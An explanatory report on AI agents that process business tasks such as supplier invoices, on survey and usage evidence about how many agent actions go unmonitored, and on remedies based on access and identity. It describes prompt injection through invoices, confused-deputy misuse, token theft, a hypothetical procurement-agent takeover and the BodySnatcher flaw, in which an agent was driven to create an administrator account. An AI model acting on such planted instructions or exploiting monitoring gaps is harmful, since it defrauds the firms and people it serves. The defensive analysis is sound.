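# AI agents in company workflows: unwatched decisions, misuse through legitimate access, and oversight

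## How an AI agent makes and carries out a business decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and acts through software tools. Companies and public bodies use agents for routine office work such as answering customers, updating records, ordering goods and paying bills. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) gives a global bank's working definition of an agentic system: one that works out a sequence of actions on its own and carries them out by calling other systems and changing their state. An agent can therefore enter a mistake directly in the ledger, where later decisions build on it, whereas somebody has to act on a chatbot's mistake before it affects other systems.

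Agents usually work inside a workflow, a series of steps that takes a business task from a starting event to a result. An orchestration platform starts workflows, connects applications and models, and passes work between agents. Examples include Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Zapier and n8n. According to security researchers at Cisco Talos, Zapier and n8n connect applications such as Gmail, Slack and Google Sheets to models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

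Paying a supplier involves all the parts. Suppose a company buys cardboard boxes at a contract price of $4.00 each, and the supplier emails an invoice for 3,100 boxes, for a total of $12,400. An agent handles the rest of the process.

### From email to payment

The arriving email is the trigger, the event that starts the workflow without anyone asking for it. The platform, not the model, monitors the mailbox and sends the agent a message with the details of the event. The agent's maker, the employee who built it and connected the mailbox, can add instructions for handling the event to this message. According to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*, triggers in Copilot Studio run on the maker's credentials. The maker gets a warning before publication because people who use the agent may reach data and systems that they are not authorised to see, as Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* explains.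 In a notice that itelio reposted, Microsoft announced a preview, from 30 July 2026, of triggers that run on the end user's credentials instead.

Next the model reads the invoice. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes the product closest to this example, in which a separate program first converts the PDF to text. The platform puts the text into a prompt with the agent's standing instructions, and the model identifies the supplier, what the invoice charges for and the amount. Reading the invoice requires no permission beyond access to the mailbox. This means any PDF a stranger sends to that address can reach the model. Microsoft recommends not giving suppliers the address, so that an employee sees each invoice first and forwards it.

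To compare prices the agent needs the contract, and here the division of labour is easy to get wrong. A language model cannot fetch anything. As Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, explains, it only produces text, and the surrounding system executes the calls and holds the credentials. A tool call is one such request to another program, to read, write, send or run something. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the loop:

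1. The application sends the model the task and a list of tools, with the form that each request must take.
2. The model answers with a structured request, for instance a contract search with the supplier's number filled in.
3. The application runs the search and returns the result.
4. The model reads the result and either requests another tool or finishes.

The model chooses what to look up, and the platform retrieves it using the agent identity. This identity consists of the account and credentials that authorise the agent's actions, and the system records those actions under it. Microsoft's invoice agent has its own user account, and Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* says that administrators assign the permission sets that limit what it can read and change. An administrator who follows the rule of least privilege, which is to give an account only the permissions its task needs, would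 let this agent read contracts but not edit them.

With the invoice and the contract in its prompt, the model then decides whether to propose paying, querying the price, refusing or asking a person. The proposal changes nothing outside the model, so this step uses nobody's permissions and the platform can still intervene. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) divides each turn of the loop into a proposal, a validation and an execution, and grades actions by how reversible they are, from read-only queries to irreversible operations such as payments. A company can set a spending limit at the validation stage. Payouts.com's finance agents work roughly this way, asking for human input when a decision falls outside preset limits, according to *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations* (Bacudo, 2026). If the box buyer's limit is $20,000, the invoice goes through without human input.

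The model now outputs another tool call with the payee, amount and date, which the platform passes to the bank or payment service. The credential is often an access token, which lets its holder use a service without logging in again. It may belong to the agent's own account or to the employee who built the agent, and the payment service accepts it either way because it is valid.

Finally, the agent records its work in the ledger and in an audit log, which lists who or what took each action, when, and under whose authority. Either record can look correct and still be wrong. One task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for general-purpose agents, has an agent match six supplier invoices line by line against purchase orders and goods receipts and post only those that match. In one variant, the first posting returns only the word "submitted", and the agent has to check the ledger to see whether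 the posting went through. An agent that assumes "submitted" means "done" leaves a false record, even though nobody intended harm or broke into the system. In another variant, a correction for rejected goods arrives while the agent is working, and an invoice that had matched no longer does. The name in the audit log can also mislead. Microsoft's invoice agent acts under its own account, so the log lists its actions under that account. But an agent that runs on the credentials of the employee who made it acts, in the words of a Microsoft training page, "as you", and its payments can look like that employee's.

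Products on sale automate different parts of this process. Microsoft's Payables Agent stops at an unposted purchase invoice and does not match purchase orders or detect anomalies. Payouts.com advertises every step from reading an invoice to paying it. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) covers a live pilot that BILL, Visa and Billtrust began in October 2026, in which agents start and complete payments of invoices that the buyer has already approved. The analyst firm Forrester finds in *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* that invoice capture already runs unattended at many organisations, but adds that "Agentic branding is widespread, but real autonomy is not."

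### Fixed paths and chosen paths

Companies automated invoices long before language models. They usually used robotic process automation, in which a software robot imitates a clerk's clicks and keystrokes according to rules its designers set in advance. The robot might pay an invoice if its price equals the contract price and otherwise put it in a clerk's queue. *Task-Level AI Readiness Assessment for Business Process Management* (2026) cites an older description of this as "surface-level" automation, which neither understands nor reasons about the process. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (2026), which compares robotic process automation with AI agents in healthcare, notes that the robots need frequent reconfiguration because web page layouts change. It cites findings that agents adapt better to such changes but may cost more to run at scale.

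If the supplier charges $4.20 a box, or $13,020 in total, the robot stops because the prices differ. A model may read further into the contract, find a clause that allows a fuel surcharge of up to 5 percent, and pay. Nobody designed those steps; the model put them together from the tools it had. In this case it was right and saved a clerk some work, but the same freedom would let it rely on a clause that does not apply.

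Most real systems lie between the two. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, drew a line that much later writing follows, between "workflows", where models and tools run along predefined code paths, and "agents", where the model directs its own process. (In ordinary business use the word workflow is wider and covers both.) *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) puts rough figures on the range:

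| Who sets the path | How far the run is deterministic | Cost in tokens, the units of text a model processes |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-coded logic, no model at run time | 100% | None |
| Pre-coded steps, with a model interpreting or classifying at set stages | About 90% | 1,000–5,000 |
| Agents reasoning within bounds, with fixed checkpoints and human gates | About 50% | 10,000–50,000 |

Ali and colleagues, who evaluated ten platforms for a bank, report that most of the enterprise deployments they observed were fixed workflows with some steps left to a model. They advise buyers to look for the minimum autonomy that reliably does the job. Microsoft's invoice agent has more freedom. Its steps "aren't hardcoded", and the AI decides each one from what is on the page. But an agent in Copilot Studio can still select only actions its author has defined.

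When a model picks the path, the same input no longer guarantees the same result. Xu writes the model's proposal as

$$\tilde a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)$$

which means that the action proposed at step *t* is a draw from a probability distribution. The model, π, computes that distribution from what it has just observed, *o*, and what the system has retrieved from memory, *m*. ASD's ACSC, in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that Australia's government cyber security centre wrote with five partner agencies in May 2026, lists three reasons why agents given identical prompts may act differently: randomness in the model, differences in the surrounding context, and changes in the environment. Developers can turn the randomness down. The other two causes remain, so a hundred correct test invoices say less about the next one than they would for a robot.

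An agent's decisions are also harder to explain afterwards than the robot's, which follow a rule that can be read. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions may be spread across prompts, tool calls and application code, which makes it difficult to reconstruct why the system took a particular path. *TRACE* (2026) gives an example in which an agent is handling a $45,000 invoice from a consulting firm. The agent's written procedure allows the standard process for anything under $50,000, but company policy has since changed to require the procurement department to review invoices over $25,000, and nobody updated the procedure. The agent's database query returns a supplier record flagged as requiring procurement review, but the agent ignores the flag because the procedure does not mention that field. The purchase order also shows procurement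 approval as pending, but the agent notes that the order's status is "approved" and the amounts match, and carries on.

A robot with the same outdated threshold would have made the same mistake, so the example does not prove that agents are worse. But unlike the robot, the agent had the contrary evidence in its own query results, and it left behind reasoning that reads like a careful case for approval. A reviewer who read only that reasoning would probably have agreed with it.

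An agent can also hand work to other agents. In the simpler arrangement that Weber describes, a router decides which of several predefined tasks an input matches and passes it to the worker built for that task. In the freer one, an orchestrator decides how to break the job into subtasks and writes the workers' prompts itself. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, simulated this at the business-software company SAP with up to 200 specialist agents, including separate agents for capturing invoices, validating them, proposing payments and executing payments. In one of the two designs they tested, a planner reads a short summary of each agent, picks the relevant ones and only then loads their full descriptions. It then draws up a graph of which agents must finish before others can start. A smaller model writes each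 agent's prompt from the task and the earlier results. Both designs did well with fewer than ten agents available and worse with 200, especially on simple tasks that needed only one to three agents. The researchers suggest that having more similar-looking agents to choose from may be the cause. The agents were mock-ups, so the scores are weak evidence of how live systems would perform, but choosing the right agents is evidently a decision in itself, and it can go wrong before any of them starts work.

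In the box invoice example, the handover means that the agent with the right to pay may never read the contract. It pays because it receives a message that the invoice is valid. ASD's ACSC describes a case in which several agents approve a payment together, each within its own narrow scope. When the result is wrong, fragmented logs make it hard to tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

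### Four states of watching

These workflows typically start from an event or a schedule and run unattended. Designers may add checkpoints where a person inspects an intermediate result, but Weber notes that no one inspects the results outside those checkpoints.

| State | The box invoice | What a person can do about an error |
|---|---|---|
| No record kept | The payment tool runs outside the platform's logging | Find it by luck, with no trail to follow |
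| Recorded but never read | The log holds every tool call, and nobody opens it | Find it by luck, then trace it |
| Reviewed afterwards | An accountant checks a sample of payments every Friday | Correct it, if the money can come back |
| Approved beforehand | A supervisor sees the payment and allows it before the bank gets the request | Stop it |

An unwatched decision is an action that nobody reviews beforehand and nobody is assigned to check afterwards. The action may leave no record, or leave one that nobody reads. A decision is still unwatched if its errors come to light only by chance. For example, a supplier will complain about a short payment, but few will complain about a double one.

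ASD's ACSC warns that tools may operate outside the boundary that a company monitors, so records can be missing even when the company has not been careless. Records can also easily go unread, since an agent's logs can be very large, repetitive and loosely structured. Microsoft's invoice agent gives its users a timeline of every step, but somebody at the company still has to open it. Microsoft also stores the prompts and responses for 20 days, for its own support staff only, so a company that discovers an odd payment two months later cannot use them.

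The state describes a single action rather than the agent, so one run can pass through several states. In the BILL pilot, a buyer approves the invoice and an agent then pays it, so the approval covers the debt but not necessarily each step of the payment. Under a $20,000 limit, a person approves larger invoices beforehand, while the $12,400 one is unwatched unless somebody checks it later. Changing the settings can also move an action from one state to another without changing the model. According to Microsoft's FAQ, a person must give approval before its agent creates a supplier or turns a draft into a purchase invoice, but review steps in the flow are meant to become optional over time, depending on configuration, according to its overview of the same product.

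### Misuse through legitimate interfaces

The inbox, the chat window and the programming interface are legitimate interfaces, meaning channels built for normal use. People can do harm through them in four main ways without breaking into anything.

- A user can get an agent to do what the user has no right to do, which makes the agent a "confused deputy", as when an insider asks a software-patching agent to clear the firewall logs while it is at it.
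- An outsider can plant instructions in an invoice, email or web page that the agent reads, so that the model treats them as orders, a technique called prompt injection.
- A thief who obtains an agent's access token can act under its name, and if the token carries broader rights than the task needs, the thief gets those too.
- An outsider can open an account on an orchestration platform and send malicious links from its trusted web address, and abuse of this kind partly explains why Cisco Talos found about 686% more emails with n8n workflow links in March 2026 than in January 2025.

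## How many agent decisions nobody watches

Nobody has directly counted the decisions that agents make unwatched. Published figures are for firms that use AI, agents that firms believe they have, downloads of agent tools, or individual tool calls at one model provider. It is hard to estimate the number of unwatched decisions from these figures. For example, if a company monitors 36 of its 37 agents, the unmonitored one might book meeting rooms, or it might pay every invoice.

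Most of the figures come from surveys, which cover many kinds of business but depend on what managers know and how they understand the question. Usage data come from the software and show what agents did, but only where the collector had access.

### The estimate of three million agents

The best-known count comes from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents and programming interfaces. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Gravitee took government estimates that 8,250 British and 77,000 American businesses have 250 or more employees. It multiplied the total by 36.9, the mean number of agents per business in its own survey:

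$$(8{,}250 + 77{,}000) \times 36.9 = 3{,}145{,}725$$

The polling company Opinion Matters ran the survey in December 2025. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, it questioned 750 people, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain. They were chief information and technology officers, vice-presidents of engineering and heads of platform management at banks and large firms. The multiplication assumes that their employers have as many agents, on average, as all large firms do, but people who manage software connections probably work at companies with more agents than most. A few large answers can also raise the mean. If ten of the 750 had reported 1,000 agents each, they would account for 13 of the 36.9 agents in the mean.

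Official statistics allow a rough check. About 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI of any kind in the months to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Britain's Office for National Statistics, the ONS, put the share at 49% for British firms of that size in June 2026. Suppose that Gravitee's respondents all worked at firms that use AI, so that the mean applies only to such firms. The total then falls to about 1.2 million:

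$$(77{,}000 \times 0.37 + 8{,}250 \times 0.49) \times 36.9 \approx 1.2\ \text{million}$$

Official surveys disagree, however. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* found that 82% of large businesses handling digitised data used AI, and applying that share to both countries gives 2.6 million agents. Estimates depend heavily on method. In a Federal Reserve comparison (2026), estimates of American AI adoption in late 2025 ranged from 18%, in a survey that counts every firm equally, to 78%, in one that weights firms by employment. Gravitee surveyed senior managers, and the ONS says surveys of senior executives tend to give higher rates because they count any use anywhere in the company.

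These totals exclude public bodies and smaller firms, and the survey behind them is a year old. Three million is a guess that could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

Government statisticians have no better count, because they mostly ask about AI in general. The ONS list of technologies covers language models, image tools, machine learning and robotics, but not agents. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues analysed about 117,000 responses to the US Census Bureau's special questions on AI, which had a response rate of around 10%, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). They found that 66% of firms using AI did so only to assist with existing tasks, and that sourcing was among the business functions least likely to use AI.

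*AI Adoption Research*, a survey commissioned by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), did ask about agents. It covered 3,500 businesses, interviewed between February and May 2025. Sixteen percent used AI, and 7% of those used agentic AI, which comes to about 1% of firms with five or more employees. The data is old for this subject, and very few of the businesses in the follow-up interviews could explain what agentic AI was. Large companies may not know whether they use agents. In the ONS survey, they were much more likely than small ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI.

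### How fast use is growing

Evidence of growth is stronger. Stein (2026) counted public agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in *How are AI agents used?* Many agents reach other software through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard released in November 2024. Under the protocol, a server is a small program that offers agents one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending an email. Stein found about 4,900 public tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Over the same period, server downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million.

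Stein sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and "action" tools, which change something outside the model. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because developers took up tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. These general tools are harder to supervise than a tool with one obvious use, such as transferring cryptocurrency, because an agent with a browser can fetch a file it needs or a piece of malware. Servers with payment functions increased from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. This 34-fold rise seems to reflect the growth in tools overall, which increased 36-fold.

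A download records an installation, and Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The data include download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and omit companies' private tools. Some of the increase probably comes from developers moving existing connections to a new standard. Servers mainly for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads, so the figures are weak evidence of how fast accounts departments are adopting agents.

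A later Anthropic report, with usage data up to April 2026, points the same way. It finds that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Businesses report slower change. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* covers a survey in which about two in ten organisations, and 31% of larger ones, were scaling up coding agents. According to *Okta’s Businesses at Work 2026 Report*, from Auth0, 82% of businesses had limited to moderate agent adoption. All of these numbers are consistent with rapid growth among programmers and cautious trials elsewhere.

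### What managers say about monitoring

Gravitee's survey is also the source of the claim that about half of all agents run unmonitored. CSO Online reports that on average 53% of a company's agents were not "actively monitored and secured". Gravitee put the unmonitored share at "nearly half" in a product announcement, and some accounts give 47%. *52% of your enterprise AI agents are running without a security log*, a blog post by t49qnsx7qt-kpanks, quotes the original report as finding that 47.1% of agents *are* monitored or secured, which leaves 52.9% and matches CSO Online's figure. The lower figure almost certainly comes from mistaking the monitored share for the unmonitored one. The same mistake may explain the 1.5 million agents in CSO Online's headline, since 47.1% of 3.15 million is 1.5 million and 52.9% is nearly 1.7 million.

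Even the correct percentage can't be used to calculate how many agents are unmonitored, because it averages companies' answers and counts a firm with three agents as much as one with 300. If firms with many agents monitor them better, the true share of unmonitored agents is lower. "Monitored and secured" also combines two criteria. A manager might exclude an agent whose every action is logged because its permissions are too broad, and include one whose dashboard nobody opens.

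The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published several surveys on agents in 2026, each paid for by a security company. Token Security, which sells software that finds and manages the accounts of agents and other programs, sponsored *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Token also helped write the questionnaire, which 418 IT and security professionals answered online in January 2026. Of these respondents, 68% claimed high visibility into their agents, yet 82% had discovered at least one agent or workflow in the past year that security or IT staff had not known about. If everyone answered both questions, at least half reported both high visibility and such a discovery.

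Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) interprets this as misplaced confidence: companies see enough to run their agents day to day, but not enough to be sure that their controls cover all of them. That is plausible, and it also suits Token, whose product finds unknown agents. However, a company that searches well will find more unknown agents than one that never looks, so finding one can be a sign of good visibility. Respondents could also answer yes if they had found a single forgotten script in a year. The 82% still deserves more weight than the 68%, because respondents can remember finding an unknown agent, while "high visibility" is their opinion of their own work. The 82% shows that companies' lists of agents are often incomplete, but not how many agents are missing.

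The Token survey also found that monitoring was largely periodic (59%), so a payment could go out well before anyone looked at it.

Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, sponsored the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). The paper reports that 54% of organisations had between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, a range too wide to distinguish one agent from a hundred. More usefully, it reports that only 15% of organisations said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. An agent without an owner has no obvious person to check its work.

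The Cloud Security Alliance ran two more surveys on similar terms for sellers of identity controls. Its *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* describes the one for Aembit, which had 228 responses. In an organization that cannot clearly distinguish the two, a reviewer who opens the audit log cannot tell which entries to check. The Alliance says the other survey, for Strata, had 285 responses in September and October 2025.

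The surveys' figures for security incidents show how much the wording matters:

| Survey | What the sponsor sells | What counted | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSO Online on Gravitee, December 2025 | A gateway for controlling agents | A security or data privacy incident "experienced or suspected" in 12 months | 88% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token, January 2026 | Discovery and management of agents' accounts | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
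| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity, published April 2026 | A security platform for agents | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |

Gravitee's 88% includes suspected incidents. The problems CIO Dive (2026) mentions alongside this figure range from deleted databases to agents acting on outdated information, which many companies would call an ordinary mistake. Different samples may explain part of the gap between 47% and 88%, but these surveys don't establish a single rate of incidents.

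Surveys about AI in general give much more reassuring figures for human checking. In DSIT's survey, 67% of AI-using businesses reported significant human input or checking, and only 2% reported none. But 85% of them used AI for language and text, and the checks they described were often somebody proofreading what ChatGPT had written. A person has to use that text before it goes anywhere, so they check it almost as a matter of course, whereas an agent can pay an invoice without anyone handling it first. DSIT's interviewers also spoke to the person responsible for technology, who would not know about tools that colleagues used without permission.

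In a 2026 survey covered by DIGIT, 87% of organisations were building or deploying agents that require human supervision, and 13% used fully autonomous agents. In the Token survey, 13% of organisations also reported fully autonomous models. The matching figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company can require supervision for one agent and leave ten others unsupervised.

### What developers and usage data show

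People who build agents can say more precisely when a person intervenes. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025, focusing on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. Of the 60 who answered the question about intervention, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams used a structured workflow with the order of tasks set in advance. Some teams limited the agent to reading data or to suggesting actions for an engineer to approve.

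This is the best evidence that many companies deliberately limit their agents' autonomy. The teams told the researchers that they gave up some capability to keep control. But an agent can still take the box invoice from inbox to ledger within ten steps, before anyone looks. A step limit keeps an agent from going off course for hours, but it doesn't ensure that a person sees the step that matters.

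Pan and colleagues recruited participants through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks, and they warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. They aimed to study successful systems, so an agent that an accounts employee built in an afternoon is unlikely to appear in their sample.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, looks at what agents did instead of what people said about them. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public programming interface, through which thousands of customers run their own agents. Anthropic's model, Claude, then read each call with the instructions and conversation around it, and classified it. The results were:

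- 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Taken at face value, these figures imply about 270,000 calls with no apparent human involvement and about 8,000 irreversible ones. The number of calls in both groups is unknown, and multiplying the percentages would not give a reliable estimate, since customers may well guard irreversible actions more closely than others.

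Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who let agents run and interrupt when something looks wrong. Its examples of complex tasks are writing a compiler and autonomously finding unknown security flaws, so the 67% may not apply to long but routine work such as processing invoices.

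The 73% figure has errors in both directions. The researchers checked the labels by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it labeled no human as involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none, for example when an agent was moderating a message that a person had written. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as an upper bound. However, a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The label "human involved" also covers both a supervisor who approves a payment and a user who typed the first request and left.

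The sample also covers only one provider and consists of single calls that Anthropic cannot join into complete runs. An agent that edits a file 200 times therefore counts 200 times, while one that makes a single large payment counts once. Some calls come from tests, and Anthropic cannot tell whether a financial trade in the data really took place. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying data themselves.

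The largest difficulty in applying the 73% average to office work is that nearly half of the calls were software engineering, while finance, sales and customer service each made up a few percent at most. The average would fit human involvement in anywhere from about 46% to 100% of the non-software calls, depending on the rate for software. Software is also unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works.

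### Which conclusions survive

There is good evidence that agent use is growing, since download counts and GitHub activity both show it and neither depends on a manager's opinion. The evidence for a move towards tools that change things comes mainly from Stein's data, but the rise is so large that it would remain even if the data contained considerable error. We can also be confident that many companies lack a complete list of their agents.

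No reliable measurement supports the claim that half of all agents run unmonitored, or the opposite claim that people supervise nearly everything agents do. Pan and colleagues and Anthropic both found a person involved at some point in most of the agent activity they could see, but they looked mainly at agents that professional developers had built. The agents most likely to run unwatched are those that someone outside IT set up and nobody listed, and these are also the agents both studies were most likely to miss.

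Approval beforehand is the easiest of the four states of watching to study, because the software records it. None of these studies can distinguish a log that somebody reads every week from one that nobody has ever opened. To do that, a researcher would have to follow individual payments, emails and record changes through a company and find out who looked at each one afterwards.

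## The view that this is a problem of access and identity

Many people who secure company networks see little new in an agent paying a fraudulent invoice. They regard an agent as a program with an account, and think the damage it can do depends mostly on what that account can reach. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies take this position in their guidance on agents. They write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and that companies should manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of inventing a separate discipline. They add that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

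Identity specialists say much the same. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that companies are repeating mistakes that identity management has struggled with for decades. Employees hand their own passwords to agents. Developers give agents long-lived keys and leave those keys in configuration files and logs. Broad roles accumulate because narrow ones take work to define. When an agent runs on an employee's laptop under the employee's account, the company may be unable to tell whether the employee or the agent deleted a file.

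This view is attractive because access limits work whatever the reason for the agent's bad behaviour. If the invoice agent cannot edit contracts, no attacker, careless colleague or model error can cause it to change one. An administrator can also list what an account may do, which is impossible for the decisions a language model might make.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Long before language models, programs were acting as confused deputies, using their own permissions on behalf of people who lacked them. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

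Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run. A customer could name a file where the compiler should put debugging information. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging information. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

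Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but some customers had legitimate access to it. It could refuse that one file name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody else later gave the compiler an extra permission.

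He says the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters". The customer who ran it gave it one authority, and the staff who installed it gave it another, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two authorities.

Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in the directory, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for it, so the compiler would never need to check a file name.

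Hardy worked for a company whose operating system was built on capabilities, so he had a product to defend. But later theory supports him on one point. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different, so capabilities are more than another way of writing down the same permissions.

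An invoice agent acts for more parties than the compiler did. It may hold the credentials of the employee who built it, follow standing instructions from the accounts department, take requests from colleagues and read text from suppliers. A user could misdirect the compiler only through a file name, but an agent accepts requests in ordinary language, so almost any sentence it reads might misdirect it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells code-security tools, predicts that agents will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the solution.

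### An audit log that looks normal

ASD's ACSC describes how this could happen in a purchasing department. A company uses an agent to manage procurement approvals and write to vendors. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to the financial systems, email and the contract store, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and that nobody had considered dangerous. Through this tool, the attacker gains all the agent's permissions and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

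The log does not help much, because every entry is accurate. The procurement agent's account did change the contract and approve the payment.

The box buyer shows why this is hard to spot. Suppose the attacker raises the contract price from $4.00 to $4.60 a box before the next invoice for 3,100 boxes arrives. The invoice is for $14,260, which is $1,860 too much. It matches the contract, so the price check passes, and it is under the $20,000 limit, so no supervisor sees it. The accountant who samples payments on Friday compares the invoice with the contract and finds that they agree. The accountant would notice the change only by looking at the signed original or wondering why an agent had edited a price. Detection software has a similar difficulty because, as the agencies point out, it usually learns what normal behaviour looks like, and here a trusted account is doing its normal work.

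The agencies invented this scenario, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen. It is useful because each step depends on a decision that a person made about access. Three changes that require no understanding of the language model could have limited the harm. If the agent could read contracts but not edit them, the price would have stayed at $4.00. If the minor tool had had its own account with few permissions, the attacker would have gained very little by taking it over. Someone reviewing the permissions after six months might have asked why an agent that compares prices could also set them.

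### BodySnatcher

A real flaw in a widely used product followed a similar pattern. ServiceNow sells a platform that large organisations use to run IT support and other internal workflows. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security for such platforms, found that an outsider with no account could impersonate any user of a customer's system, including administrators, and direct the system's AI agents. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). Four design failures made it possible.

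The first was a shared secret. ServiceNow had a chatbot that customers could connect to outside applications such as Slack. When the company added AI agents, it supplied new connections for them, and each connection accepted a fixed secret as proof that a request came from a trusted application. The secret was the same for every customer, so one leak would have exposed every customer that had these connections switched on.

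The second failure was in how the connection verified users. Once an application had presented the secret, the connection accepted an email address as proof of the user's identity, without requiring a second proof such as a code from the user's phone. Anyone with the secret could therefore impersonate a user by giving that person's work email address, which is rarely private.

Costello considered the risk from these two failures alone to be fairly small, but the agents made it serious. Without the agents, the worst outcome he describes is a misleading message to support staff in a colleague's name.

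The third failure was that agents could run outside the channels meant for them. Any active agent would run if the user had the necessary permissions, and the platform treated the outsider as that user. People generally believed that an agent in live use had to be assigned to a channel first. Even an agent that a customer had never put to use, and had perhaps forgotten, was available.

Finally, ServiceNow supplied customers with an example agent that could create a record in any database table. User accounts and administrator roles on such a platform are also records in tables. In his demonstration, Costello got the agent to create a new account with full administrative rights.

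AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow repaired it for most of the customers whose systems it hosts and told customers about it. Those who run the software themselves had to install an update. The flaw became public on 12 January 2026, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. GCVE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation in ServiceNow AI Platform* (2026) includes an assessment by the US cyber agency CISA that also lists exploitation as "none". An attack could have been hard to recognise afterwards, though, because the platform would have carried out the attacker's requests under the impersonated user's name.

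BodySnatcher is a very strong case for the access view. Nobody had to trick the model, because the platform had identified the requester as an administrator and the agent did what an administrator is entitled to ask. The official record classes the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", a category that would also fit Hardy's compiler. Costello writes that agents "significantly amplify the impact of traditional security flaws", and the difference between sending a misleading message and creating a new administrator supports this. But this is one case, found by a firm that specialises in configuration errors, so it doesn't show what share of agent failures are of this kind.

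ServiceNow replaced the secrets and removed the example agent. AppOmni calls these "point-in-time fixes", because customers can build an equally powerful agent themselves. It recommends requiring a second proof of identity whenever a connection links a person to an account, reviewing each agent before it goes live, and removing agents that nobody uses. ServiceNow's management tool flags agents as dormant after 90 days without use.

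### What the remedies do

ASD's ACSC recommends giving each agent a separate identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificate. The agent signs messages with a private key, which it never has to share, and other systems check the signatures against the matching public key. The company also keeps a registry of its agents, refuses access to any agent or key not listed, and regularly compares the registry with the agents actually running. This comparison matters because the surveys of unknown agents suggest that many registries would start out incomplete.

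An agent may exist for only a few minutes, so nobody can set up its account by hand. One solution is attestation, in which the infrastructure checks what program is running and where before issuing it an identity. SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying software, works this way.

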